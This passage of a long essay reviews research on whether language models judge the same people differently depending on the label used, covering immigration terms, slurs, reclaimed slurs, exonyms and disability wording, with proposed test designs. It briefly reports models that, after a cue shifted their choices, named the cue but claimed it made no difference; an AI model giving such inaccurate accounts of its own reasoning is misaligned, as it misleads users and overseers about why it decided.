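The same reader suggested that xAI might have trained Grok 4 Fast to ignore how positive or negative descriptions are, which would explain why its rates for race and sex were nearly equal too. The exchange-rate formula allows another explanation. If Grok's choices respond more to the number of people, its slope a is larger, and every ratio moves toward 1 even if Grok reacts to the words at least as strongly. That can't fully explain the result, since in a separate experiment Grok valued a year of Vladimir Putin's life at about one ten-thousandth of a year of the footballer Lionel Messi's. Publishing the fitted slopes alongside the exchange rates would let readers tell the two explanations apart.

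### How much depends on the question

The strongest criticism of exchange rates is that the model may interpret the question differently from the researchers. When asked whether it prefers that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims survive a terminal illness, it may treat the options as two pieces of news, with no suggestion that the other group will die. A critic reran the published code on GPT-4o with the consequences spelled out, so that the choice was between saving the 600 Christians while the 500 Muslims die and the reverse. With the new wording, the value of one Japanese life fell from about 6.2 American lives to about 1.7, and the value of one atheist fell from 5.9 Christians to 1.4.

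On a logarithmic scale, the rewording removed about 70% of the gap between Japanese and American lives. If it did the same for GPT-5's immigration labels, the factor of 11 would shrink to about 2. This is only an illustration, because the rewording was tested on a different model and nobody has tried it on GPT-5's immigration labels. If the two names mean the same people, the news that an undocumented immigrant has recovered is the same as the news that an illegal alien has recovered, so the ambiguity can make an existing reaction to the words look larger but can't create one.

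One of the researchers behind the method replied that the model was meant to compare states of the world, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states. He added that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. He took this to mean that models have both quick and considered values, rather than no values at all. For questions about labels, this is probably the most important gap in the immigration results, because many current models reason by default.

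Forcing a choice may also create preferences that a model would not otherwise express. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same eleven countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and on a four-point scale without that option. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on the five-point scale, but its answers on the four-point scale again produced an unequal ranking of countries.

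Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings largely result from how researchers ask. Their result fits the earlier idea that wording can tip a choice between options that someone has not ranked. But if wording only breaks ties, it should not matter when the options are unequal. A model that valued all lives equally would save five illegal aliens over one undocumented immigrant, while GPT-5's exchange rate implies that it would usually save the undocumented immigrant. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their experiment does not show whether GPT-4o would still say "No preference" when one group is much larger.

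The task a model is doing also affects how it values outcomes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five settings: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the smallest; for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 3.68 times. The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but outcomes about human lives in different regions were among the least stable.

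The figures 2.47 and 11 are on different scales, so comparing them can't show that the label effect is well above the noise. Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's utility by another's, while Arctotherium calculates the rate at which people are traded for people, which depends on the exponential of a difference in utilities. With utilities of 3 and 1 and a slope of 0.5, the first method gives a ratio of 3 and the second gives e^4, or about 55. A modest shift in utilities could therefore change the second kind of rate by much more than 2.47.

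Trhlik and colleagues also found that the bare question, with no surrounding task, was the second most unusual of the five settings. Nearly all published exchange rates, including those for immigration, come from this setting, so there is no reason to treat them as an average of how a model behaves elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* raises a further doubt by reporting a gap between the preferences models state in such tests and what they do.

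Wording can still sway models that reason before answering. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models to choose between saving two groups of one to ten people, such as Americans and Nigerians. They then added a short cue favoring one group, for example that saving it would make the user happy. The cues moved choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers reran the original question. When models reasoned first, emotional appeals and users' stated wishes had less effect, but worked examples that favored one group had more.

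This suggests a way to test why a loaded name has an effect. A user who writes "illegal aliens" hints at his politics, and a model might be adjusting its answer to suit him. If so, the label effect should shrink when the model reasons, as the effect of the emotional appeals did, and when the prompt says that a clerk picked the term at random. If instead the word makes the people seem less worth saving, saying who chose it should make little difference.

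Asking the model to explain its choices would be a poor substitute for such an experiment. In some of Blandfort and colleagues' trials, a cue significantly shifted the model's choices in the opposite direction from the one intended. In 78% of those trials, the model correctly identified the cue afterward but said that it had made no difference.

### The same words in surveys of people

American campaigners have long argued over these terms because they believe the terms change public opinion. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes tested that belief with survey experiments in a 2013 article, *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*. They varied the adjective for immigrants in questions about policies such as legalization and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to people who arrived as children. The adjective made little difference to support for the policies, and the arguments that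 accompanied a policy generally mattered more.

The survey and the model experiment asked for different things, so a factor of 11 or 40 doesn't establish that models are far more sensitive to names than people are. The survey's respondents judged policies that many of them already had opinions about, while the models had to choose between lives. The survey also varied only the adjective, whereas the comparison between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" changes the noun too. People might also show a large label effect if they had to make hundreds of such choices with no option to call two groups equal. It would be easier to give models the survey's policy questions with each adjective in turn and see whether their support changes more than the respondents' did.

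## Slurs, reclaimed slurs and neutral words

"Illegal alien" can be a bureaucratic term or a hostile one, so it gives a model only weak evidence of the writer's attitude. A slur is usually much stronger evidence of hostility. But groups also reclaim slurs, and their members can then use them affectionately. How a model should interpret a slur depends on who is using it and on what it adds to the meaning of its neutral counterpart, though philosophers still disagree about what slurs add.

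### What a slur adds

Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, argues that the insult is part of what a slur means. In his view, the meaning comes from the stereotypes and discriminatory practices of a racist institution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula, which in simplified form is

ought to suffer P, because of being D, because of being N,

where P stands for kinds of mistreatment, D for stereotypes and N for the group's neutral name. "Mary is a Limey" might then mean that Mary ought to be kept out of good jobs because she is cold and devious, all because she is English. Nobody deserves that for being English, so Hom holds that such words apply to no one. On his view "Mary is a Limey" is false even if Mary is English, whereas Frege would have called it true.

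If there are no Limeys, then "Limeys" and "the English" do not co-refer, so label invariance, a rule about co-referring labels, does not strictly apply to them. A model still has no reason to judge the English less favourably. When a user asks whether Limeys are honest, the model should reject the assumption in the word and answer about English people. It can also infer something about the user from the word, but not that he believes every stereotype behind it. Hom compares slurs to "water", which people use competently without knowing any chemistry.

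Christopher Potts treats a slur as an expression of feeling. He represents one person's feelings about another as an interval between −1 and 1, with a narrower interval for a more intense feeling. If Bill is indifferent to George, the interval is [−1, 1]. When Bill calls George a slur, it might shrink to [−0.5, 0]. Nothing about George has changed, so a model that reads Bill's remark should revise only its view of Bill. One objection is that Bill could produce the same shift by saying "Here comes George!" in a contemptuous voice. The numbers therefore don't capture the distinctive feature of a slur, that it insults George as a member of a group.

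Elisabeth Camp's account does include the group. She argues that a slur signals the speaker's allegiance to a perspective, a way of thinking and feeling about the people it names. So a model should predict that the speaker thinks badly of the group in general, not only of George. Camp adds that hearing a slur activates this perspective even in listeners who reject it. Something similar could happen in a language model, because hostile remarks about a group often follow a slur in its training text. If so, her account would describe how a slur might lower a model's rating of the group, but it would not justify the lower rating.

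Anderson and Lepore (2013), in *What Did You Call Me?*, argue that slurs communicate no offensive content and offend because using them breaks a prohibition. On this account, a question about Limeys is a question about the English and should get the same answer. A model would need other evidence to tell whether the speaker broke the taboo out of hostility, out of ignorance or because he belongs to the group. Critics reply that swear words are also taboo without insulting any group, and that people usually ban a slur because something is already wrong with it. *Slurs, synonymy, and taboo* (2022) acknowledges that the view has had little support and proposes a version in which the taboo is part of the word's conventional meaning.

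Lepore and Stojnić later traced a slur's offense to associations with its sound or spelling. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, replies that racists have used "Monday" as a code word for a racial slur, although its sound and spelling are inoffensive. Conversely, a common Mandarin filler word sounds like that slur but has a completely different use. A moderation system that searched for banned strings of letters would miss "Monday" used as a slur.

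Any account of slurs also has to explain reclaimed ones. Hom sees reclamation as a protest. When a group member uses the slur for a fellow member, the speaker is also one of its targets, so listeners who don't think she hates herself look for another motive, such as solidarity or politics. When an outsider uses the word, hostility is a much more obvious motive. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, points out that reclaimed words still give offense when people use them as slurs, so a model can't simply reclassify them from insults to friendly names.

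### Two separate errors

Suppose a manager shows a model a message about a new warehouse and asks it to rate, from 0 to 100, how reliable English suppliers are and how hostile the message's author is to the English. The table gives invented examples of reasonable answers for three versions of the message.

| Message | Reliability of English suppliers | Author's hostility to the English |
|---|---|---|
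| "The English have opened a warehouse", author unknown | 70 | 5 |
| "The Limeys have opened a warehouse", author unknown | 70 | 40 |
| "The Limeys have opened a warehouse", author English | 70 | 10 |

If the model lowered the suppliers' reliability to 55 on reading "Limeys", it would be marking down English people because of what somebody called them, and any English supplier could lose a contract as a result. If it kept the hostility score at 40 after learning that the author was English, it would be treating a group member's friendly joke as hatred, and the author's post could be removed.

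A model that ignored the difference between the two words would avoid both errors, but it would rate the author's hostility at 5 in every row and so miss a hint that the unknown author may dislike the English. Label invariance therefore suits loan decisions better than moderating posts.

Most of the evidence about language models and slurs concerns content moderation. It can show that models misclassify friendly uses of slurs, but not that they judge a group more negatively when a slur is used for it.

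### How much the choice of slur matters

For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues began with 3 million tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for tweets that used a slur in a seemingly harmless way but that an automatic classifier scored as highly toxic. They removed the slurs to make 109 templates, including one in which the writer wishes for another "[slur]" as a coworker. They then filled the gap in each template with each of eight slurs, from "queer" to much harsher words.

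Two of six transgender and non-binary annotators rated each post, once as if the author belonged to the group that the slur names and once as if the author were an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member wrote them and 82.4% if an outsider did.

These figures show why a rule that looks only at the word can't work everywhere. If a share p of the authors on a platform are members, the expected share of harmful posts is

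0.155p + 0.824(1 − p),

which falls below half when p exceeds about 48%. Removing every such post would usually be a mistake in a forum where most authors are members, and usually correct in one where few are. The templates came from tweets that looked harmless, so with ordinary posts the share of members would probably have to be higher before removal became the worse policy.

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Google's Perspective API, and three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the posts that would be harmful if a member of the group had written them, but only 18% of the posts it flagged met that standard. The figures were 90% and 19% for LLaMA 2, and 65% and 24% for Mistral. Telling the models that the author was a member helped little, but adding four worked examples with explanations raised the share of correct flags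 to 31% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for LLaMA 2.

The researchers also report that models did worst on posts that clearly came from a member, for instance because the author wrote "us". Their measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of flagged posts that are harmful and R (recall) is the share of harmful posts that the model flags. On these posts no language model scored above 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

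That result is weaker than it looks, because precision tends to fall when fewer posts are harmful. The published recall figures imply that only 15 of these 464 posts were harmful. That number and GPT-3.5's precision of 5% imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts. The same calculation gives roughly 80% for the full set. Clear signs of membership therefore seem to have made GPT-3.5 less likely to flag harmless posts, though it still flagged most of them.

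To measure how much the choice of slur affected the scores, Dorn and colleagues fitted the regression

harm score = β₀ + Σ βⱼSⱼ + ε,

where Sⱼ is 1 if the post contains slur j and 0 otherwise, and ε is whatever the choice of slur leaves unexplained. The choice of slur accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores under the basic prompt, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. The figure for the models fell as the prompt gave them more context.

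The researchers put every slur into the same templates, so the harsher slurs did not appear in harsher sentences. But some of the eight slurs refer to lesbians or gay men and others to transgender people, so the 19% combines the effect of the label with the effect of the group. Comparing each slur with the neutral name for the same people would separate the two effects, and Dorn and colleagues suggest such a comparison as future work.

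### When the author's identity changes the answer

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to other communities. The researchers collected 300 posts, 100 each containing the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. Their 21 annotators belonged to the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities that have reclaimed these words. Each annotator said whether a moderation system should report a post as hate speech if the author belonged to the community, and whether it should if the author did not.

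The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, which uses only the text of a post, so the score doesn't depend on who wrote it. For each slur, the gap is the average of |h − s| over all the posts containing it, where h is the share of annotators who would report a post and s is the post's Perspective score.

| Slur | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
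|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the answers annotators gave when they imagined an outsider had written the post. Perspective's score s is the same in both columns, so the two gaps can't differ by more than the average change in the annotators' answers h. Those answers must therefore have changed by at least 28 percentage points on average (0.42 − 0.14) when the annotators imagined a different author, and no single score could have matched both sets, however well the system analyzed the text.

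Other mistakes had nothing to do with the author's identity. One post said that smoking 20 cigarettes at once was insane, using a British slang word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported the post if an in-group member had written it.

The annotators also disagreed a good deal among themselves. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored no higher than 0.33 on any question for any slur. Human answers about a single post are therefore uncertain, although averages over 100 posts are steadier. Chance and colleagues also don't want platforms to solve the problem by guessing who belongs to which group, because they think this would support surveillance.

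### Do newer moderation systems do better?

Platforms are replacing Perspective with language models that follow written policies. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard). The researchers checked each system against the annotators' majority vote on whether a use was reclaimed or derogatory.

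They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the three slurs together, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system could have been right 59% of the time by always answering "reclaimed". Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

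The systems agreed least with the annotators about the n-word, where kappa was zero or negative for nearly every system. Chance and Chang see this as a burden that falls disproportionately on Black users. Disagreement among the annotators may explain part of the pattern. They agreed no better than chance about whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed, and a system can't reliably match a majority vote that might have gone the other way with different annotators. The annotators agreed slightly more about the f-word and most about the b-word, and the systems' results follow roughly the same order.

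WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, whichever slur it contained, and nearly every derogatory one, so noisy labels can't explain its results. Its designers meant it mainly for conversations between people and chatbots, and the researchers had to count its verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory", so the test may underrate what WildGuard can recognize. But a platform that removed every post WildGuard flagged would still have removed all the reclaimed ones.

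Adding definitions to the prompt raised the F1 score for reclaimed uses by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because it became more lenient overall. Its estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the definitions could let more abuse through.

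The definitions also changed the models' explanations. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "identity", became common, and "reclamatory" was one of the most distinctive words in explanations of *derogatory* verdicts. An explanation that mentions a community's identity therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model took that identity into account. The general-purpose models in the audit are all from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

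### Keywords can mislead in both directions

The tests of reclaimed slurs mostly find harmless posts that systems flag. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, also found hostile statements that models failed to flag. They asked four small models (Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek 7B) whether 2,121 sentences were ableist toward autistic people, meaning prejudiced against them because of a disability. They checked the answers using 283 sentences that two autistic graduate students had labeled the same way.

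The models often labeled sentences with "aspie" or "autie" as ableist, even when writers used these words to describe themselves. "Aspie" comes from Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis now part of autism. The models almost always gave sentences with explicit slurs the same label, including some in which the writer quoted a slur to object to it. Yet they did not label sentences that described autism as a "deficit" or an "illness" as ableist, even after seeing 58 examples of such language that people had labeled anti-autistic.

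The study does not report how often the models misjudged "aspie". The prompt also required them to explain each answer in under five words, which may have encouraged them to point to a keyword. The study is therefore better evidence that these mistakes occur than of how common they are.

Replacing each slur with a neutral name before the model reads the text would not solve the problem. If a writer used "aspie" as a sneer, changing it to "autistic person" might make the insult look harmless, and the model would still accept the sentences about deficits.

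### The missing test of judgments about the group

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a model's answers about the same people when the prompt uses a slur for them and when it uses the neutral word.

Several studies come close to measuring how slurs change a model's judgment of a group. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) tested how GPT-4o-mini handles slurs by having it paraphrase sentences containing them, which it occasionally refused to do. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) had GPT-4 rate the hatefulness of posts containing slurs for Muslims, and the scores were consistently high. Those scores are reasonable for the posts, but they don't show how GPT-4 judges Muslims.

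An older experiment came closer to the right comparison. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, had early language models such as BERT complete questions of the form "Why are parents so…?" for 382 social groups. They scored each completion y by

log [ P(y | group named) / P(y | group hidden) ].

Choenni and colleagues' list contained both "gay people" and slurs for gay people. Subtracting one label's score from another's cancels the "group hidden" part and leaves the usual measure of a label effect in word probabilities. They did not report that comparison, and any difference could have reflected knowledge of the speakers who use each label rather than an opinion of gay people.

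A better test would use either "the English" or "the Limeys" in the warehouse messages, but ask about "English suppliers" both times. If their rating fell by more than the noise floor after "Limeys", the model would be marking down English people for another person's choice of word. A second question, about the author's hostility, would show whether the model had detected the slur. Further versions could state that the author was English. The tester should also count refusals, because if a model refuses more often after a slur, the remaining answers may not be comparable.

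There is also a philosophical reason to use the neutral name in the question. If the tester asked how reliable Limeys are, Hom could object that no Limeys exist. A question about English suppliers is acceptable on all the accounts, and none of them provides a reason to rate those suppliers lower because the writer of a message called them Limeys.

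## Outsiders' names, chosen names and the form of a description

An exonym, a name outsiders use for a group, is weaker evidence of hostility than a slur. Someone who uses a slur usually means to insult, while someone who says "Eskimo" or "Gypsy" may mean no harm and may simply have grown up with the word, even if many of the people it names prefer another. An exonym gives a model no better reason than a slur does to judge the group less favorably.

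### Why one name can't always replace the other

Kaplan explains in *Inuit or Eskimo* that linguists believe "Eskimo" comes from a word meaning "netter of snowshoes" in Innu, an Indigenous language of Canada. That meaning is hardly insulting, but many or even most Alaska Natives now find the name unacceptable, largely because outsiders imposed it. They increasingly prefer names from their own languages, such as "Inuit", which means "people".

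Replacing "Eskimo" with "Inuit" can change who a question is about. "Eskimo" covered both the Inuit and the Yupik, who have their own name for themselves. Some speakers now use "Inuit" for both, but Kaplan often says "Inuit and Yupik people" instead. A model that lists Yupik among the languages of "Eskimos" but not of "Inuit" may just be using the narrower sense of "Inuit". Asking about a family in Greenland rules out that explanation, because Greenland's Indigenous people are Inuit.

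"Gypsy" probably arose because western Europeans mistook the Roma, whose ancestors came from India, for Egyptians. Toma (2019), in *Roma versus Gypsy*, adds that the Romanian equivalent, "țigani", may come from a Greek word for "untouchable" or a Turkish word for "poor". Many Roma call themselves "Rom", meaning "man". Activists object to "Gypsy" because outsiders chose it and it recalls persecution, including about five centuries of slavery in Romania, but some Roma still prefer the name. The Council of Europe used both names for almost ten years before it dropped "Gypsy" in 2005.

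Here the chosen name can be broader than the outsiders' name. European Union documents use "Roma" for a range of groups that includes Sinti and Travellers. A Sinti family may see "Roma" as another outsiders' name.

### A politer name with a worse result

Campaigners for a new name often hope it will lead the majority to treat the group better. Toma tested the effect of "Roma" in a national survey in Romania in 2015 and 2016. Some respondents heard "Roma" in two questions, and the others heard "Gypsies". The first question asked them to place themselves on a scale from 0, meaning that these people do not deserve equal rights with everyone else in Romania, to 10, meaning that they do. The second asked whether they liked these people less or more than others.

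For the question about rights, the fitted equation was

score = 7.68 − 0.37R + 0.17A,

where R is 1 if the respondent heard "Roma" and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the statement in favor of equal rights came first. "Roma" therefore lowered support for equal rights by 0.37 points. With 1,952 respondents and a standard error of 0.16, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.68 points. The standard error also implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the name shifted the average by only about a tenth of that. It had no detectable effect on how much people said they liked the group.

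One explanation is a backlash against political correctness. Among respondents who were uncomfortable with having a Roma neighbor, "Roma" lowered support for equal rights by 0.93 points, compared with 0.14 among the rest. But the difference was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Toma measured prejudice in three other ways.

The survey's design suggests another explanation. Before these questions, every respondent had heard "Roma" seven or eight times, while only half had heard "Gypsy", and only once. The switch to "Gypsies" may have reminded some people of discrimination and led them to give more generous answers. The experiment had no neutral third name for comparison, so it can't show whether "Roma" lowered support or "Gypsies" raised it.

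Earlier experiments with people compared pairs such as "Black" and "African American", or "homosexual" and "gay". According to Toma, the results were mixed, and people sometimes reacted more negatively to the more politically correct name. Toma suggests this might be because some researchers tested names that were still new, such as "African American" in the 1990s. If so, those results may be a poor guide to how people react to the same names today.

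The two pairs are also different kinds of comparison, so there is little reason to expect the same result for both. "Black" and "African American" are both chosen names. Activists promoted "Black" in the 1960s in place of "Negro", although some worried about its connotations among white people. Some Black Americans don't identify with African roots. "Homosexual" sounds clinical, while many gay people call themselves "gay", so that pair is closer to a comparison between an outsiders' name and a group's own name.

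Language models learn from text written in many periods. *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) describes a gap between the changing language of communities and the language in training data. A model's judgments of a group might therefore partly reflect how writers regarded the group's name when it was new.

### The missing test of exonyms

No published study appears to test whether a language model judges the same people differently when they are called "Gypsies" instead of "Roma", or "Eskimos" instead of "Inuit". There is probably no such study of "Sámi", the chosen name of the Indigenous people of Europe's far north, and "Lapps", the outsiders' name for them.

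The closest work on Roma is *Large Language Models and Thematic Analysis* (2024), in which a model analysed online comments. It usually filed derogatory comments about Roma under mild headings such as "Ethnic Misunderstandings and Identity Confusion". Experts classed one of these comments as hate speech because it used a derogatory name. The model missed what the name conveyed about the writer, but that doesn't show how the name affected its judgment of Roma.

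Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, tested 23 models on 270 marginalized groups from 25 countries by putting each group's name into the same sentences. They designed the test to compare groups, but adding a second name for some groups would make it a test of label effects as well.

It is hard to predict which name would lead a model to judge the group more favorably. Romanian institutions write "Roma", while "Gypsy" is still used in informal speech. A model's training data may contain "Roma" mostly in reports about poverty and discrimination, and "Gypsy" in insults but also in songs and novels, so either name could have the worse associations.

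A good test could tell the model that Romania's 2011 census counted about 620,000 Roma, or about 620,000 Gypsies, and then ask Toma's two questions about "these people". The census figure makes both names refer to the same population. Using Toma's questions would let researchers compare the model's label effect with the 0.37 points found among Romanians. For "Inuit" and "Eskimos", the prompt could specify Greenland, so that a difference couldn't arise because "Eskimos" can also include the Yupik.

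As with the immigration labels, each conversation should contain only one of the names, and some versions should say that a clerk picked the name at random. The researchers would also need neutral rewordings of each question to measure the noise floor. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure stereotypes, used 100 English rewordings written by Claude Opus 5.5 for this purpose.

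Testing several pairs of names would help explain any effect. If a model gave lower ratings under "Gypsies", "Eskimos" and "Lapps" alike, it might be reacting to the impoliteness of outsiders' names in general. If only one pair showed an effect, the associations of those particular names would be a better explanation.

### "Autistic person" and "person with autism"

Two descriptions can also differ only in their form. *Person-first* wording puts the person before the condition, as in "person with autism", and *identity-first* wording puts the condition first, as in "autistic person". These two forms suit a test of label invariance unusually well because they refer to the same people and name the same condition.

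*Exploring an e-learning community's response to the language and terminology use* traces person-first wording to the disability rights movement of the 1970s, particularly the self-advocacy of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Psychologists, teachers and governments then adopted it. But many autistic people dislike it, and *AUTALIC* (2024) cites research in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred identity-first wording. A model that treats person-first wording as the respectful form could therefore go against the wishes of most autistic people.

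Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early measurements of disability phrases in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*. They used the guidelines of three American organizations to sort 56 phrases into recommended ones, such as "a blind person", and non-recommended ones, such as "a sight-deficient person". They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase, and recorded how much Perspective API's toxicity score changed. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.007 for recommended phrases and 0.057 for non-recommended ones.

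Part of that gap could be appropriate, since "an insane person" is a ruder phrase than "a person with depression". Those two phrases also describe different people, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gap. The list included both "a deaf person" and "a person who is deaf", but the averages don't separate the two forms.

The effect of recommended phrases was small on average but larger in short sentences. "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a blind person" 0.39 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. All three are harmless, so here the mention of a disability raised the classifier's score even when the phrase was polite. Hutchinson and colleagues found a likely source in a large set of online comments, where human raters had labeled 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

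More recently, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) used both forms for autism in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*. They gave models two versions of the same task. One told the model that it was "an autistic person" looking for statements that were ableist toward "autistic people", and the other used "a person with autism" and "people with autism". The researchers do not report whether the answers differed. Any difference could have come from either the model's assumed identity or the group's name, because the wording changed both. A simpler test would leave out the role and change only the group's name.

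The strongest evidence on newer models comes from prompts containing contested disability terms. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, tested Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 on 175 prompts, 18 of which contained such terms. People with disabilities helped write the categories of harm and judge the answers. The judges rated 18.8% of the answers to those 18 prompts harmful. Across all 175 prompts, the figure was 17.5% when the two judges of an answer agreed, and 23.6% after another judge settled the disputes. Contested terms therefore don't seem to have made harmful answers much more or less common, although 18 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

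The researchers also warn that whether a term is polite depends on where it is used. "Handicapped" is an official word in French but offensive in English, so a list of approved terms for one country may be wrong for another.

Polite names haven't removed stereotypes from current systems. Researchers at Special Olympics International and Oregon State University asked five popular models for stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports that the models, including ChatGPT and Claude, consistently portrayed those with disabilities as childlike and dependent. This is an effect of the group described, and replacing "people with intellectual disabilities" with another respectful phrase might not reduce it.

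### Several names for one racial group

A model can be consistent across two names only if it treats them as names for the same group. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that one model does. The study used 18 names for four American racial and ethnic groups, including "a white person", "a Caucasian" and "a European American" for one group.

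The researchers told the model to take on one identity and then gave it another person's account of an emotional event, such as feeling sad after job rejections. The model rated the intensity of that person's emotion from 0 to 100. They repeated this for every pairing of names and for 6,050 events, then converted the average ratings to a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The empathy gap was

δ = (average rating within groups) − (average rating between groups).

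For Llama-3.1-8B, δ was 1.73 for race and ethnicity. It was 1.16 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.66 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B and 0.58 for Mistral-7B.

A model could produce a gap just by reacting to repeated words, for instance by giving a high rating when "a Caucasian" reads about "a Caucasian". But only 18 of the 86 within-group pairings (5² + 4² + 3² + 6²) repeat the same name. The full grid has 361 cells because it also includes the unspecified "a person". If only the 18 repetitions had a higher rating and all other cells were equal, each repetition would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the rest, and δ would be about (18/86) × 4.6, or 0.96. Llama-3.1-8B's gap is much larger, so it must also have given higher ratings to some pairs of different names for the same group.

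Many of those names still share a word, as "a white person" and "a White American" do. Cases in which "a European American" reads about "a white person" would be the most informative, because the model would have to connect the two names without a shared word. Averaging the gap over all the names hides these cases.

### Naming what usually goes unnamed

"European American" is an unusual phrase partly because American writers often don't mention that someone is white. Linguists call a description *marked* when readers would have assumed something different without it. People say "female CEO" more often than "male CEO", and "same-sex wedding" more often than "heterosexual wedding". Naming the usual case suggests that the writer had a reason to mention it.

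In writing about white people, that reason is often conflict over race. In a 2021 test of GPT-3, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* found that "supremacist" was the largest model's most distinctive word for white people. Mentioning any race can have a similar effect. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large collection of training text, measured the sentiment of words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The average was negative for every racial group and lowest for Black people. The researchers suspected that news reports describing suspects were partly responsible.

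Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, show how this can mislead a test of bias. They put names for six racial groups into sentences such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." They then asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Their measure for a group X was

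d(X) = FPR(X) − average FPR of all groups,

where FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of positive or neutral sentences that the model wrongly called negative. On one of the three sets of sentences, d was significantly above zero for white people in most of the models they had trained for the task. Several models had a similar but smaller excess for African Americans and Asians.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against white people. They think it more likely that the word "white" made the sentences unlike those in the training text, but they say this needs further investigation. One check would be to compare the white cartoonist with a cartoonist whose race isn't mentioned. Another would be to try "European American". If unfamiliar wording causes the errors, this rarer name might cause even more.

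Because d compares each group with the average, an unusual effect from one group's name also changes the results for the others. If the word "white" added 6 percentage points to the error rate for white people and affected nobody else, the average across six groups would rise by 1 point, and d would fall by 1 point for each of the other five. A test could then understate a real bias against African Americans.

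Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026), in *QueerGen*, avoid part of this problem by including people whose gender and sexuality the prompt doesn't mention. They gave 14 models sentences to finish with one word, such as "The cousin dreams of being a". In other versions the cousin had a non-queer marker such as "straight" or "cisgender", or a queer marker such as "gay" or "transgender". A program called VADER then scored each added word from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The order of the average scores varied:

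| Average sentiment, from most to least positive | Models |
|---|---|
| Non-queer marker, no marker, queer marker | Most BERT and RoBERTa models, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek R1 |
| No marker, non-queer marker, queer marker | BERT Base, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o |
| Non-queer marker, queer marker, no marker | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

GPT-4o Mini was the only model that gave queer-marked people the most positive words.

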